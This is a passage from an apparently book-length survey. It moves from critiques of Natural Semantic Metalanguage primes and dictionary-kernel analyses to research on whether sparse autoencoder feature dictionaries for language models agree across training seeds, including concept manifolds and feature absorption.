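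The journal *Theoretical Linguistics* had hosted the same debate in 2003, around an article by Uwe Durst that defended NSM. Riemer reports two of the contributions. Chris Barker cited the philosopher Saul Kripke's argument that proper names and words for natural kinds, such as "water", resist paraphrase. Lisa Matthewson doubted that explications are written in ordinary language, free of technical devices. NSM's grammar gives some support to her doubt, because it forbids ordinary sentences such as "she felt good about it", which makes explications at least unusual as English.

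Riemer also questions the canonical contexts, the sample sentences that linguists use to identify a prime. "This person can't move", which is meant to show the bodily sense of MOVE, could also describe someone who can't move house or can't change their mind. Durst called the bodily sense quite unambiguous, but Riemer replied that it would still fit an undertaker who can't shift a heavy corpse and a person who can't raise one eyebrow. To convey the intended sense, a fieldworker has to describe a situation, perhaps one with a wheelchair, in words far more complex than MOVE. This is less damaging than it sounds, because explaining a sense in complex words doesn't make the sense complex. But the match between two languages still depends on explanations that aren't written in primes.

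His most serious criticism is of the substitution test. To check that an explication adds and loses nothing, someone has to compare its meaning with the word's, and they can rely only on a speaker's intuition. Semanticists have no neutral measurement like a star's height above the horizon, which astronomers can agree on before they agree on a theory of stars. NSM linguists themselves consider ordinary descriptions of meaning unclear and culturally biased.

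People can still correct one another's intuitions about paraphrases. If a definition of "break" also fits "Pete took the clock apart", anyone can object that taking a clock apart isn't breaking it, and the definition then has to change. Every theory of word meaning relies on judgements like these, and Riemer concedes that the problem would matter less if NSM linguists didn't claim special objectivity. The criticism refutes their claim to special objectivity, but the individual explications still have to be judged on their merits.

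### Languages that seem to lack a prime

NSM claims that every language has an exponent for every prime, so a single language that lacks one would refute the claim. The linguists Jürgen Bohnemeyer, Daniel Everett and Olesya Khanina have each challenged it, Bohnemeyer over time words in Yucatec Maya, Everett over quantity words in Pirahã, and Khanina, in 2008, over the prime WANT. Goddard and Wierzbicka replied to Khanina in 2010.

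Some challenges of this kind rest on poor data. Goddard discusses two philosophers, Rom Harré and Michael Krausz, who argued that Wintu, an extinct language of California, has no equivalent of "I". They took a Wintu sentence meaning "my mother is ill" to be about a compound body made of the speaker and the mother. The linguist whose work they used had suggested the translation "My mother got sick on me". Her article also mentions a Wintu word for "I", which Harré and Krausz left out.

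More often, a language has a word, but the word seems too general. In Pitjantjatjara, an Aboriginal language of Australia, the verb *kulini* covers thinking, listening and heeding, and one researcher concluded that its speakers can't distinguish them. Goddard replies that the verb has three meanings, each with its own sentence pattern. Similarly, English "see" can mean "understand", as in "I see what you mean", but it is still a word for vision. German *wenn* can mean "if" or "when" in sentences about the future, but German has other words for "when", *als* and *wann*. In Japanese, a verb ending in *-ba* can express either a condition or a time, and adding *moshi* leaves only the condition.

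These replies are reasonable individually, but together they make the universality claim hard to refute. Suppose a language uses one word for the meanings A and B. A critic says that the word has a single broad meaning, so the language lacks A. An NSM linguist says that the word has two meanings, one of which is exactly A. If linguists can always choose the second description, the only possible counterexample is a language with no word that overlaps with A, which will be very hard to find for a meaning as general as thinking or doing.

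The linguist therefore needs a rule, fixed in advance, for when a word has two meanings. Goddard relies on sentence patterns, but a difference in pattern can't be enough, because SAY has several patterns and NSM linguists still count it as one prime. Riemer accuses them of applying the grammatical evidence selectively. The specialists' disagreement over the Bunuba root *ma-* shows how much the choice of rule can matter.

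The claim does have empirical content, though, because NSM linguists have dropped candidate primes, including "imagine" and "world", when languages turned out to lack them. Goddard also grants that "sun", "hand" and "break" have no exact equivalents in some languages. Most of the primes appear to have recognisable counterparts in the languages that linguists have checked. The remaining disputes appear to be about how to count meanings, which data from more languages alone won't settle.

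### How far do ordinary words match?

NSM linguists expect most words other than the primes to differ in meaning between languages. Researchers have measured these differences on a large scale using two methods, which led to opposite conclusions about the role of culture.

Youn, Sutton and colleagues (2015), in *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics*, studied which meanings share a word, which linguists call colexification. They chose 81 languages from different families and regions, and 22 basic meanings such as SUN, WATER and MOUNTAIN. They looked up the translations of each meaning, then translated those words back to see what else they meant. In Lakhota, a single word covers the sun, the moon and a month. Japanese links the sun to divinity and time. The team treated two meanings as closer the more often they shared a word across the sample.

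The resulting network had three clusters: one for water, one for stone and mountains, and a looser one that ran from earth to sky. The team then divided the languages by geography, climate, landscape and whether they had a literary tradition, and built a tree of meanings for each group. The trees were more alike than expected by chance. In every group, for example, SEA and SALT were closer to each other than either was to SUN. The differences between groups were also no larger than those between random samples of languages, and the team concluded that culture and environment had no significant influence.

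One of their results is a reason for more caution. To compare two trees, they took every set of three meanings and checked which two each tree placed closest together. The trees for the Americas and Oceania disagreed on 56% of these sets, while unrelated trees would disagree on about 67%, since there are three possible answers. The shared structure is real but loose, and with only 81 languages to divide into groups, the study could easily miss a moderate effect of culture.

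Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured how people use words instead. They took 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages and represented each word by a vector computed from the contexts in which it occurs in Wikipedia. Vectors from different languages don't share coordinates, so the team compared each word's similarities to its neighbours. In English, "beautiful" has a similarity of 0.55 to "colourful", 0.53 to "love" and 0.51 to "delicate". In French, the similarities of *beau* to the translations of those words are 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The team correlated such similarities across each word's 100 nearest neighbours, starting from each language in turn, and used the average of the two correlations as the word's alignment.

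Two collections of English text, compared with each other, averaged only 0.53, so a perfect score of 1 is not a realistic target. Against that benchmark, number words, kinship terms and words for periods of time aligned very well across languages, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42 and "dog" 0.37, but "water" scored only 0.28, and "feather" and "branch" 0.12. Words aligned better between languages whose cultures were more similar, even after the team allowed for shared history and geographic distance. Culture, history and geography together explained about 36% of the variation in alignment between pairs of languages.

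The contrast with Youn and colleagues comes largely from the method. When Thompson and colleagues calculated alignment from colexification, they also found no significant link with culture. But that measure was much worse at predicting how bilingual people rate translations. Words in two languages can have the same list of senses but differ in which sense speakers use most. In *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023) re-examined the same 22 meanings using word vectors from 35 languages. For 20 of the 22, languages spoken closer together had more similar meanings.

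Lewis and colleagues also found that concrete words match better across languages than abstract ones, whereas Thompson and colleagues had found no such relationship. Lewis and colleagues used 10,000 words and compared each with all the others, not only with its nearest neighbours. Relationships between words within a group, such as foods or body parts, were fairly similar across languages, but relationships between groups were much less similar.

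None of this refutes the primes, as Thompson and colleagues acknowledge. It does rule out the assumption that ordinary words label the same ready-made concepts everywhere, but NSM linguists have always rejected that assumption. The result for "move" is more awkward for them, because MOVE is a prime and yet the word scored only 0.14, barely above "feather". An NSM linguist would answer that the score mixes all the senses of "move" and that only one of them is the prime. That may well be true, since words with many senses generally aligned worse, but it again appeals to polysemy. A proper test would have to separate the senses before measuring them.

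### What a short list leaves out

Even if every language has the primes, they might not be enough to state the full meaning of every word. The linguist Ray Jackendoff, who also believes in universal primitives, accepts that analysis leaves some meaning that nobody can state, while Wierzbicka holds that it need not leave any.

Colour words are the standard difficulty. Anything blue is coloured, so "coloured" looks like part of the meaning of "blue", but the rest of the meaning can't be named without mentioning blue. With "bachelor", by contrast, removing "man" leaves "unmarried". Fodor and colleagues used the example of blue against definitions in general. Pitt replies that a word's meaning can have parts even if the word has no definition. He cites the philosopher Jerrold Katz, who gave colour words special elements that mark them as different from each other but have no conceptual content.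 This amounts to labelling whatever "blue" means beyond "coloured". Dwight Bolinger had already criticised an earlier scheme by Katz and Fodor, in which a limited stock of recurring markers represented the systematic part of a word's meaning.

A paraphrase of "blue" can mention something blue, such as a clear sky, which helps a reader who has seen one. Someone who has never seen colours would learn when to use the word, but not what blue looks like.

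Early artificial intelligence researchers encountered the residue in practice. In the 1970s, Roger Schank and Yorick Wilks represented sentence meanings with small sets of primitives so that a program could draw the same conclusions from different wordings. But much of what a reader needs to know is too specific for such a set. *Designing Statistical Language Learners* (Lauer, 1995) gives the example of "dinner plates", which are plates for dinner, and "dinner scraps", which are what dinner leaves behind. A program told only that plates are objects and dinner is an event can't determine which relation applies. Lauer instead had a program learn statistical associations between concepts from the text of an encyclopedia.

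Defenders of primitives can say that this is knowledge about dinner, not part of the meaning of the word. NSM linguists often make that distinction, but Riemer notes that they also write very detailed explications, so it is unclear where meaning ends and knowledge of the world begins. If whatever an explication omits counts as knowledge of the world, no omission can show that the primes are too few. *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, which defends the meaning representations of artificial intelligence, gives a different answer. It appeals to a tradition from Wittgenstein and Quine in which meaning depends on how whole structures relate to each other and to the world, so no single symbol has to express it alone.

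Goddard makes a smaller concession. He quotes the poet Marina Tsvetaeva, who wrote that some things cannot be thought in another language. He believes English speakers can in principle express any thought about the Russian *duša*, roughly "soul", by spelling it out in primes, but in practice only with great difficulty, while Russians do it with one word. The claim that the primes are complete is at least credible for words like this, but it is weak for colours, tastes and smells.

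### Which words does a dictionary need?

The last objection is that some other list might do just as well. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014) turned this into a question about graphs by asking how many words a reader must already know to learn all the others from the dictionary alone.

They drew an arrow from each word to every word that it helps to define, ignoring grammatical words such as "not" and "is". Consider a dictionary with six entries:

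- *big*: not small
- *small*: not big
- *old*: not young
- *young*: small, and not old
- *toddler*: one who is small and young
- *baby*: a very young toddler

No definition uses "baby", so a reader who knows the other words can learn it, and it can be removed. No remaining definition then uses "toddler", so it can be removed too. The reduction stops there because the other four words all help to define something. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues call the remaining words the kernel, and every dictionary has exactly one.

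The kernel is enough to define everything else, but it is larger than necessary. "Big" and "small" form a loop because each is defined using the other, and so do "old" and "young". A reader who knows "big" and "old" can work out "small" and "young", and then "toddler" and "baby". In general, a set of known words is sufficient if it includes at least one word from every loop. A smallest such set is called a MinSet. Here there are four MinSets of two words each: big and old, big and young, small and old, and small and young. The dictionary provides no basis for choosing among them. Thirty separate loops of two words would give more than a billion MinSets.

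The kernel also divides into a core and a satellite. "Big" and "small" form the core because they depend on no words outside their own loop. "Old" and "young" form the satellite because they depend on "small". Each MinSet in the example contains one word from the core and one from the satellite, and every MinSet in real dictionaries also contains words from both parts.

The team analysed four English dictionaries, using only the most common meaning of each word:

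| | Cambridge | Longman | Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings analysed | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Core | 2,009 | 1,786 | 7,977 | 6,392 |
| Satellites | 232 | 540 | 2,978 | 3,410 |
| MinSet | 373 | 452 | 1,396 | 1,094 |

A MinSet contains between 1% and 2% of a dictionary's words, and each dictionary has a vast number of MinSets. Finding one is a very hard computational problem, and even after several days of computing, the figures for the two large dictionaries are only close to the minimum. Words in the core tend to be more frequent and learned earlier than words in the rest of the dictionary. The satellites are more concrete.

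A MinSet of 373 words from an existing dictionary can't show that 65 primes are too few, even though the count leaves out grammatical words, which include primes such as NOT, IF and BECAUSE. Lexicographers don't write definitions to use as few different words as possible. The Cambridge and Longman editors meant to use a controlled vocabulary of 2,000 words but didn't keep to it. NSM linguists write new definitions specifically to remove the loops.

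The point about uniqueness is harder to answer. NSM linguists keep both members of pairs such as BIG and SMALL, which avoids an arbitrary choice and makes their list more like a kernel than a MinSet. But a kernel is unique only for a given set of definitions. If the editor of the six-word dictionary changed the entry for "small" to "like a baby", no definition would use "big" any longer, so "big" would drop out of the kernel. "Baby" and "toddler" would take its place, although no word had changed its meaning.

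## Do dictionaries trained on one model agree?

An English dictionary offers no basis for choosing among its many MinSets. Feature dictionaries may have the same problem, and researchers can test for it by comparing training runs that differ only in their random seed. If the model had one natural set of features and training reliably found it, two runs would produce the same entries in a different order.

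### Matching two dictionaries

Entry 500 of one run has no connection with entry 500 of another, so researchers first have to match the entries across runs. The simplest rule pairs each entry with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, but several entries may get the same partner. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

Suppose entry A1 has a cosine of 0.9 with B1 and 0.3 with B2, while A2 has 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2. The Hungarian algorithm uses each entry only once and maximises the total cosine, so it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.1 rather than 1.0. Researchers usually count a pair as the same feature if its cosine is at least 0.7, so nearest-neighbour matching finds two matches and the Hungarian algorithm finds one.

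Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a stricter version. They ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder directions, which determine when entries switch on, and once on the decoder directions. They counted an entry as shared only if it got the same partner in both runs, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. The threshold is necessary because the two pairings can largely agree even when few of the pairs are close, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

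### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The two dictionaries were trained on the same eight billion tokens in the same order, and they shared 42% of their entries. Dictionaries of about 131,000 entries trained on Meta's larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's entries still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added dictionaries, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that falls to zero.

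Many of these orphans make sense to people. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test of accuracy. Its assigned partner in the other run, with a cosine of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. A single run therefore misses features that people would have understood.

Runs agreed more after longer training, but larger dictionaries agreed less, as did dictionaries with more active entries per token. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline, with matches for 91.8% of entries at a size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, although the largest dictionary also had twice as many active entries. This is further evidence against the hope that a large enough dictionary will converge on the model's true features.

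A much larger experiment gives a more favourable picture. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry *i* of one run, they calculated a reappearance rate:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with an entry whose cosine to } i \text{ is at least } 0.7}{95}$$

The mean was about 0.75. About 52% of entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. With more training, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

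The gap between 75% and 42% is due partly to differences in models, layers and dictionary sizes, and partly to the matching rule, since Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of rule to the same dictionaries. About 50% of the live entries passed the decoder test and about 35% passed the stricter one. Paulo and Belrose also fed every run its data in the same order, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. This probably makes their dictionaries easier to match than fully independent ones.

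The recurrence depends partly on what the model has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the stable group collapsed. Automatic descriptions of the entries in that model's dictionary could still score well, so finding a feature again in a second run is stronger evidence for it than a convincing description.

### Which features recur

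Stable and unstable features differ in content. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, the unstable ones mostly responded to spelling, such as "Tor" or "wr" at the start of a word. Stable ones more often responded to meaning or grammar, for example to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable features. The word "phrase" occurred in 4.1% of the descriptions for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

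Most of what the dictionary contributes also comes from the stable features, the ones another run would find. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random sample of stable features, then four times as many unstable ones, because those are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* seems to contradict this. It ranks entries by how much worse the model's predictions get when each one is removed. In five models, including GPT-2, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important entries had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 entries chosen at random. The cause is a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the activations because a few activation values are enormous.

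One direction can produce many different features. For example, an autoencoder can rebuild the point (1, 0) from the entry (1, 0) with weight 1, or from (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with weight 0.625 each, since their second coordinates cancel. Many autoencoders use TopK, which limits the number of active entries but not the size of their weights. If the limit allows both entries, the two solutions are equally good under TopK, and each seed produces its own mixture. A penalty on the sum of the weights favors the first solution, because its weights total 1 instead of 1.25.

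Autoencoders with such a penalty agreed on 95% to 100% of their 50 most important entries in all eight models compared, while TopK autoencoders agreed on 5.5% to 90%. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, agreement among the top 50 in the affected models rose to between 73% and 99.5%, but agreement across whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. The mixtures make up only about 1% of the live entries, so they can dominate a ranking without much affecting the random samples that Gerasimov and colleagues switched off.

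Researchers often say that frequent features are the ones that recur, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, repeats this. It is true at the extremes. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched entries between runs on Pythia 160M. The rarest entries, active at most about twice per million tokens, had an average cosine of 0.51 with their partners, and the most frequent had 0.96. Those two groups contained only 160 of about 16,000 entries, and averages for the rest ranged from 0.74 to 0.89, with wide variation at every frequency.

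*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) tested how well frequency predicts stability. Given one stable and one unstable entry, choosing by frequency alone identified the stable one 61% of the time on Pythia 70M and about 49% on GPT-2, compared with 50% for guessing. Crowding, the average cosine similarity between an entry and its ten nearest neighbours in its own dictionary, was a much better predictor, scoring 82% on Pythia. Combining six such measurements raised this to 87%.

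Lim and colleagues had expected crowded entries to be less stable, because a crowded region seems to allow more freedom in where entries are placed. They suggest that crowded regions may instead hold important concepts, which every run represents with many entries. To test whether crowded entries were just more likely to match by chance, they rotated the second dictionary at random. After the rotation, no pair reached a similarity of 0.7, and crowding had no predictive value. In the original dictionaries, matched entries also responded to the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the next-closest entry in the other run showed almost no correlation.

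### The same space with different axes

An unstable feature may be missing from the second run, or the second run may have covered the same region of activation space with different directions. The 0.7 test can't tell these cases apart. Take the three axes of ordinary space, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), as one dictionary and these three arrows as another:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2)$$

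Each arrow has length one, since 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. They are also perpendicular to each other. For the first two, for example, the products of the coordinates are −2, 4 and −2, which add up to zero. Three perpendicular arrows span all of three-dimensional space, so both dictionaries can describe every point in it. But the cosine between an arrow and an axis is just one of the arrow's coordinates, so all nine cosines are either 2/3 or −1/3. None reaches 0.7, and the test finds no shared features at all. (A sparse autoencoder can't use negative weights, so it would also need the opposite of each arrow, but that doesn't produce a cosine above 2/3 either.)

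Sparsity could favor one of the two dictionaries. The point (1, 0, 0) needs one entry from the first and three from the second, so if the activations lay mostly along the axes, sparsity would favor the first. If they were spread evenly in all directions, it would favor neither, and the result would depend on the seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that this happens in GPT-2. They found the few directions that best summarised one run's unstable features. Those directions summarised the unstable features of other runs almost as well as the other runs' own best directions did. They then built artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 features reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

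The artificial plane is a much simpler case than GPT-2. By the team's measure, the unstable features in GPT-2 occupy 59% to 65% of the 768 available dimensions, or at least 450. A subspace with 59% of the dimensions contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The comparison with the other runs' best directions is more informative, but the shared region is still very large. Gerasimov and colleagues say only that the mechanism can produce unstable features, not that it explains all of them.

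Lim and colleagues consider their correlations evidence against this account, because a matching feature that responds to the same tokens is unlikely to be an arbitrary direction from a shared region. But they measured those correlations for stable features, and the account is meant to explain the unstable ones, so both teams can be right.

### Concept manifolds

When activations fill a region without favouring any axes, it may be because the concept is continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed only in a day, a colour, an age or a temperature, and plotted the activations. The days of the week formed a ring, and the colours formed a curved surface arranged by hue and lightness. Such a shape is called a concept manifold. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed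 the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

Bhalla and colleagues therefore replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of points on manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i)$$

Here *S* is the small set of concepts present, $m_i$ is the value of concept *i* (such as Wednesday), and $f_i$ maps that value to a point in activation space. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the usual picture.

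A dictionary can represent the ring of days in several ways. It *captures* the ring if a small, fixed group of entries can reconstruct every day. Two entries are enough if they span the plane of the ring and both weights are positive everywhere on the ring. It *tiles* the ring if different entries cover different stretches of it, for example one entry per day. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling with hardly any overlap between entries *shattering*. In *dilution*, many overlapping entries are active for each day, and no small group accounts for the whole ring.

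Their theorem gives conditions under which a dictionary captures a manifold. The manifold must lie in a flat subspace of *k* dimensions, and *k* of the dictionary's entries must span exactly that subspace. If all the dictionary's entries also point in sufficiently different directions and the reconstruction error is small, an ideal sparse decoder will rebuild the manifold from those *k* entries. "Sufficiently different" means that every pair of entries has a cosine below 1/(2*k* − 1), which is 1/3 for a ring. Real dictionaries are unlikely to meet this condition. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 0.56 and 0.84 for three ordinary dictionaries trained on an image model. The theorem also assumes an ideal decoder, and a trained encoder may not find the solution even where it exists.

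Bhalla and colleagues tested these ideas on artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The dictionaries captured the shapes best when about four entries were active at a time. They shattered the shapes when fewer entries were active and diluted them when many more were. The team also trained five types of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many entries each needed to rebuild a manifold. All five needed many more entries than the manifold has dimensions, so they were diluting it. In the case of calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit, switching on every ten years, while others indicated the decade.

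This could explain why seeds disagree, since there are many ways to cut a ring into pieces and many pairs of axes for a plane. However, the experiments examined how dictionaries represent manifolds and did not test whether two seeds do so differently. Two seeds could also cut a ring differently and still match. With five evenly spaced directions in a plane, any other direction in it is within 36 degrees of one of them, which gives a cosine of at least 0.81. Two runs that each covered the plane of the days in this way would therefore pass the 0.7 test wherever they cut the ring. Mismatches are more likely where a manifold needs more dimensions or where the entries also point partly out of the plane, as presumably happened in Gerasimov and colleagues' artificial data.

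If manifolds are the real units, researchers should compare groups of entries. Bhalla and colleagues grouped entries by whether they tend to switch on together or exclude each other, using a statistical model from the physics of magnets. The method recovered the manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping by cosine similarity failed because entries that cover different parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions. They call the method a workaround because many entries respond to a mixture of things, which blurs the groups.

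### Making the runs agree

Researchers have also tried to build agreement into the training. Fel and colleagues require each entry to be a weighted average of real activations, or to stay close to one. On the image model DINOv2, this raised the average cosine between matched entries from 0.54 for a TopK autoencoder to 0.93, while the variance explained fell only from 89.5% to 89.3%. In a separate test with collages of known objects, the new dictionaries separated the objects with about 95% accuracy instead of 82%.

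Part of the agreement may come from how the dictionaries are initialized. To save computation, Fel and colleagues average over 32,000 cluster centres instead of all the activations, and in their published code each entry starts at one of these centres. If all runs share the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues also tried the method on text and couldn't get competitive reconstructions.

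They had more success with pooling. They collected the entries from several runs, removed duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable features. However, some entries drifted towards less reproducible directions during that training, presumably because those directions help with reconstruction.

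Another approach gives the entries an order. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to reconstruct activations from only its first few entries, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on, so the early entries have to be broadly useful. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to every possible cut-off instead of a handful. On artificial data, the resulting dictionaries came much closer to the true features. On Gemma 2 2B, their early entries agreed better across seeds than those of Matryoshka autoencoders, but the advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 entries, and agreement was lower over the whole dictionary.

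Jedryszek and Crook penalised large encoder and decoder weights in dictionaries trained on Pythia 70M, and the share of live entries that passed the strict test rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the setting they examined most closely, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 entries alive. The number of shared features therefore rose much less than the percentage, from at most 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from the dictionary's smaller size.

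The encoder may be another source of disagreement. *Aligned Training* (2026) improves agreement by tying each entry's encoder direction to its decoder direction. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder and searches for the best sparse weights for each activation separately. On artificial data with 3,072 equally common features, TopK autoencoders found almost all the true directions, with an average cosine of 0.98, but with 12,288 features the average cosine fell to 0.18. The new method recovered nearly all the true directions in all 16 settings. On real language and image models, its dictionaries agreed across seeds 17.6% more than the average of six other methods. That is a much smaller gain than on the artificial data, whose features were independent directions by construction.

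### Should consistency be a standard?

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction error. If features change with the seed, nobody can reproduce a finding about a particular feature, and people have to label every new dictionary from scratch. They measure agreement by pairing features across runs with Hungarian matching, then averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M reached 0.80, which they take as proof that high consistency is achievable.

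An average cosine of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of the features are shared. In the three-axis example, the average would be 0.67 even though no pair passes the 0.7 test. In the team's favour, a language model compared descriptions of matched features and rated their similarity 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine was above about 0.58, but only 1.7 when it was near 0.1.

Their theoretical case is weaker. They adapt a theorem by which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from order and scale, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with *k* active entries and meet a condition that makes recipes unique. For a dictionary of *d* entries, the theorem uses a specially chosen set of

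$$n = k \binom{d}{k}^2$$

examples. With 16 entries and three active at a time, that is 940,800. With 16,384 entries and 64 active, as in Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, the number has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples might be enough, but real autoencoders don't reconstruct perfectly either.

Song and colleagues also found TopK to be among the most consistent designs, but Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with a penalty on the weights agree more, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The difference may come from entries that are rarely active. Song and colleagues' penalised autoencoders had many of these, which pulled down the average. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of entries were unstable in one penalised autoencoder, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but the penalised autoencoder explained less of the variance (83% instead of 89%).

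Dictionaries can match the true features well and still disagree with each other. Song and colleagues trained dictionaries with 160 entries on artificial data that had only 80 true features. The dictionaries matched the true features well (0.95) but agreed with each other less (0.77), because each run filled its spare entries differently. Dictionaries can also agree and be wrong, since every run may learn the same compound instead of the features that make it up. But across Choi and colleagues' artificial data sets, dictionaries that agreed more were usually closer to the truth (correlation 0.90). Researchers therefore have a good reason to report consistency, as long as they also state the matching rule and the dictionary size.

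Dictionaries from two training runs on the same model agree well on very frequent features and on the broad regions of activation space that features occupy, but much less on the individual entries that divide up those regions. People label and cite these individual entries, so a claim that a model has a particular feature needs support from at least a second run.

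## Can learned features be split into smaller ones?

A feature that appears in every training run can still be a compound of simpler ones. Researchers have looked for such compounds by comparing dictionaries of different sizes and by training a second dictionary to break down the features in the first. Many features divide into parts that people can name, but it is less clear that those parts are indivisible.

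### Splitting and absorption

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same model, several narrower entries often replace a broad one. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary it became three entries, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Splitting does little harm if people can recognise the pieces. *A is for Absorption* gives the example of two entries for words that start with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase, which anyone can combine.

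Splitting a feature often produces features that are less basic than the original. When "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry", the new features stand for kinds of mathematics, not components of the concept. A lexicographer would use "mathematics" to define "algebra", not the reverse.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. One dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has an entry that switches on for words starting with S, but not for "short". A different entry, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, switches on instead. To test whether this entry also carried first-letter information, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in activation space for "starts with S". The "short" entry had a cosine of only 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of the S entry's, but it was about five times as strongly active, so it contributed roughly as much along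 that direction. Switching it off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the S component from the entry.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let *p* be the direction for "starts with S" and *c* the direction for whatever else is special about "short", both of length one and perpendicular. The activation for "short" is then *p* + *c*. A dictionary with the entries *p* and *c* needs both of them, each with weight 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with the entries *p* and (*p* + *c*)/√2 needs only the second, with weight √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Other words with S cost the same in both. The encoder must also keep the *p* entry off for "short", which it can do with the weights *w* = *p* − *c*:

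$$w \cdot p = 1, \qquad w \cdot (p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, so training favors the second. The first entry then means "starts with S, except for 'short'", and a reader who looks only at the words that activate it most strongly would miss the exception.

The same can happen whenever one concept implies another. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives the example of a dictionary that may learn one entry for India and another for Asia except India. Most measurements use the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts.

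*A is for Absorption* found absorption in every dictionary it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Its measure probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores cases where the main entry is only weakened or where several entries share the absorbed information. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of the measure and calls the entries that absorption produces "gerrymandered".

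### Moving entries between dictionaries

A larger dictionary could contain finer versions of the entries in a smaller one, or information that the smaller one lacks. Leask and colleagues distinguished these possibilities with a method they call stitching. They added an entry from the larger dictionary to the smaller one and measured the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the entry has added missing information, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. They call such entries reconstruction features and can swap them for their counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

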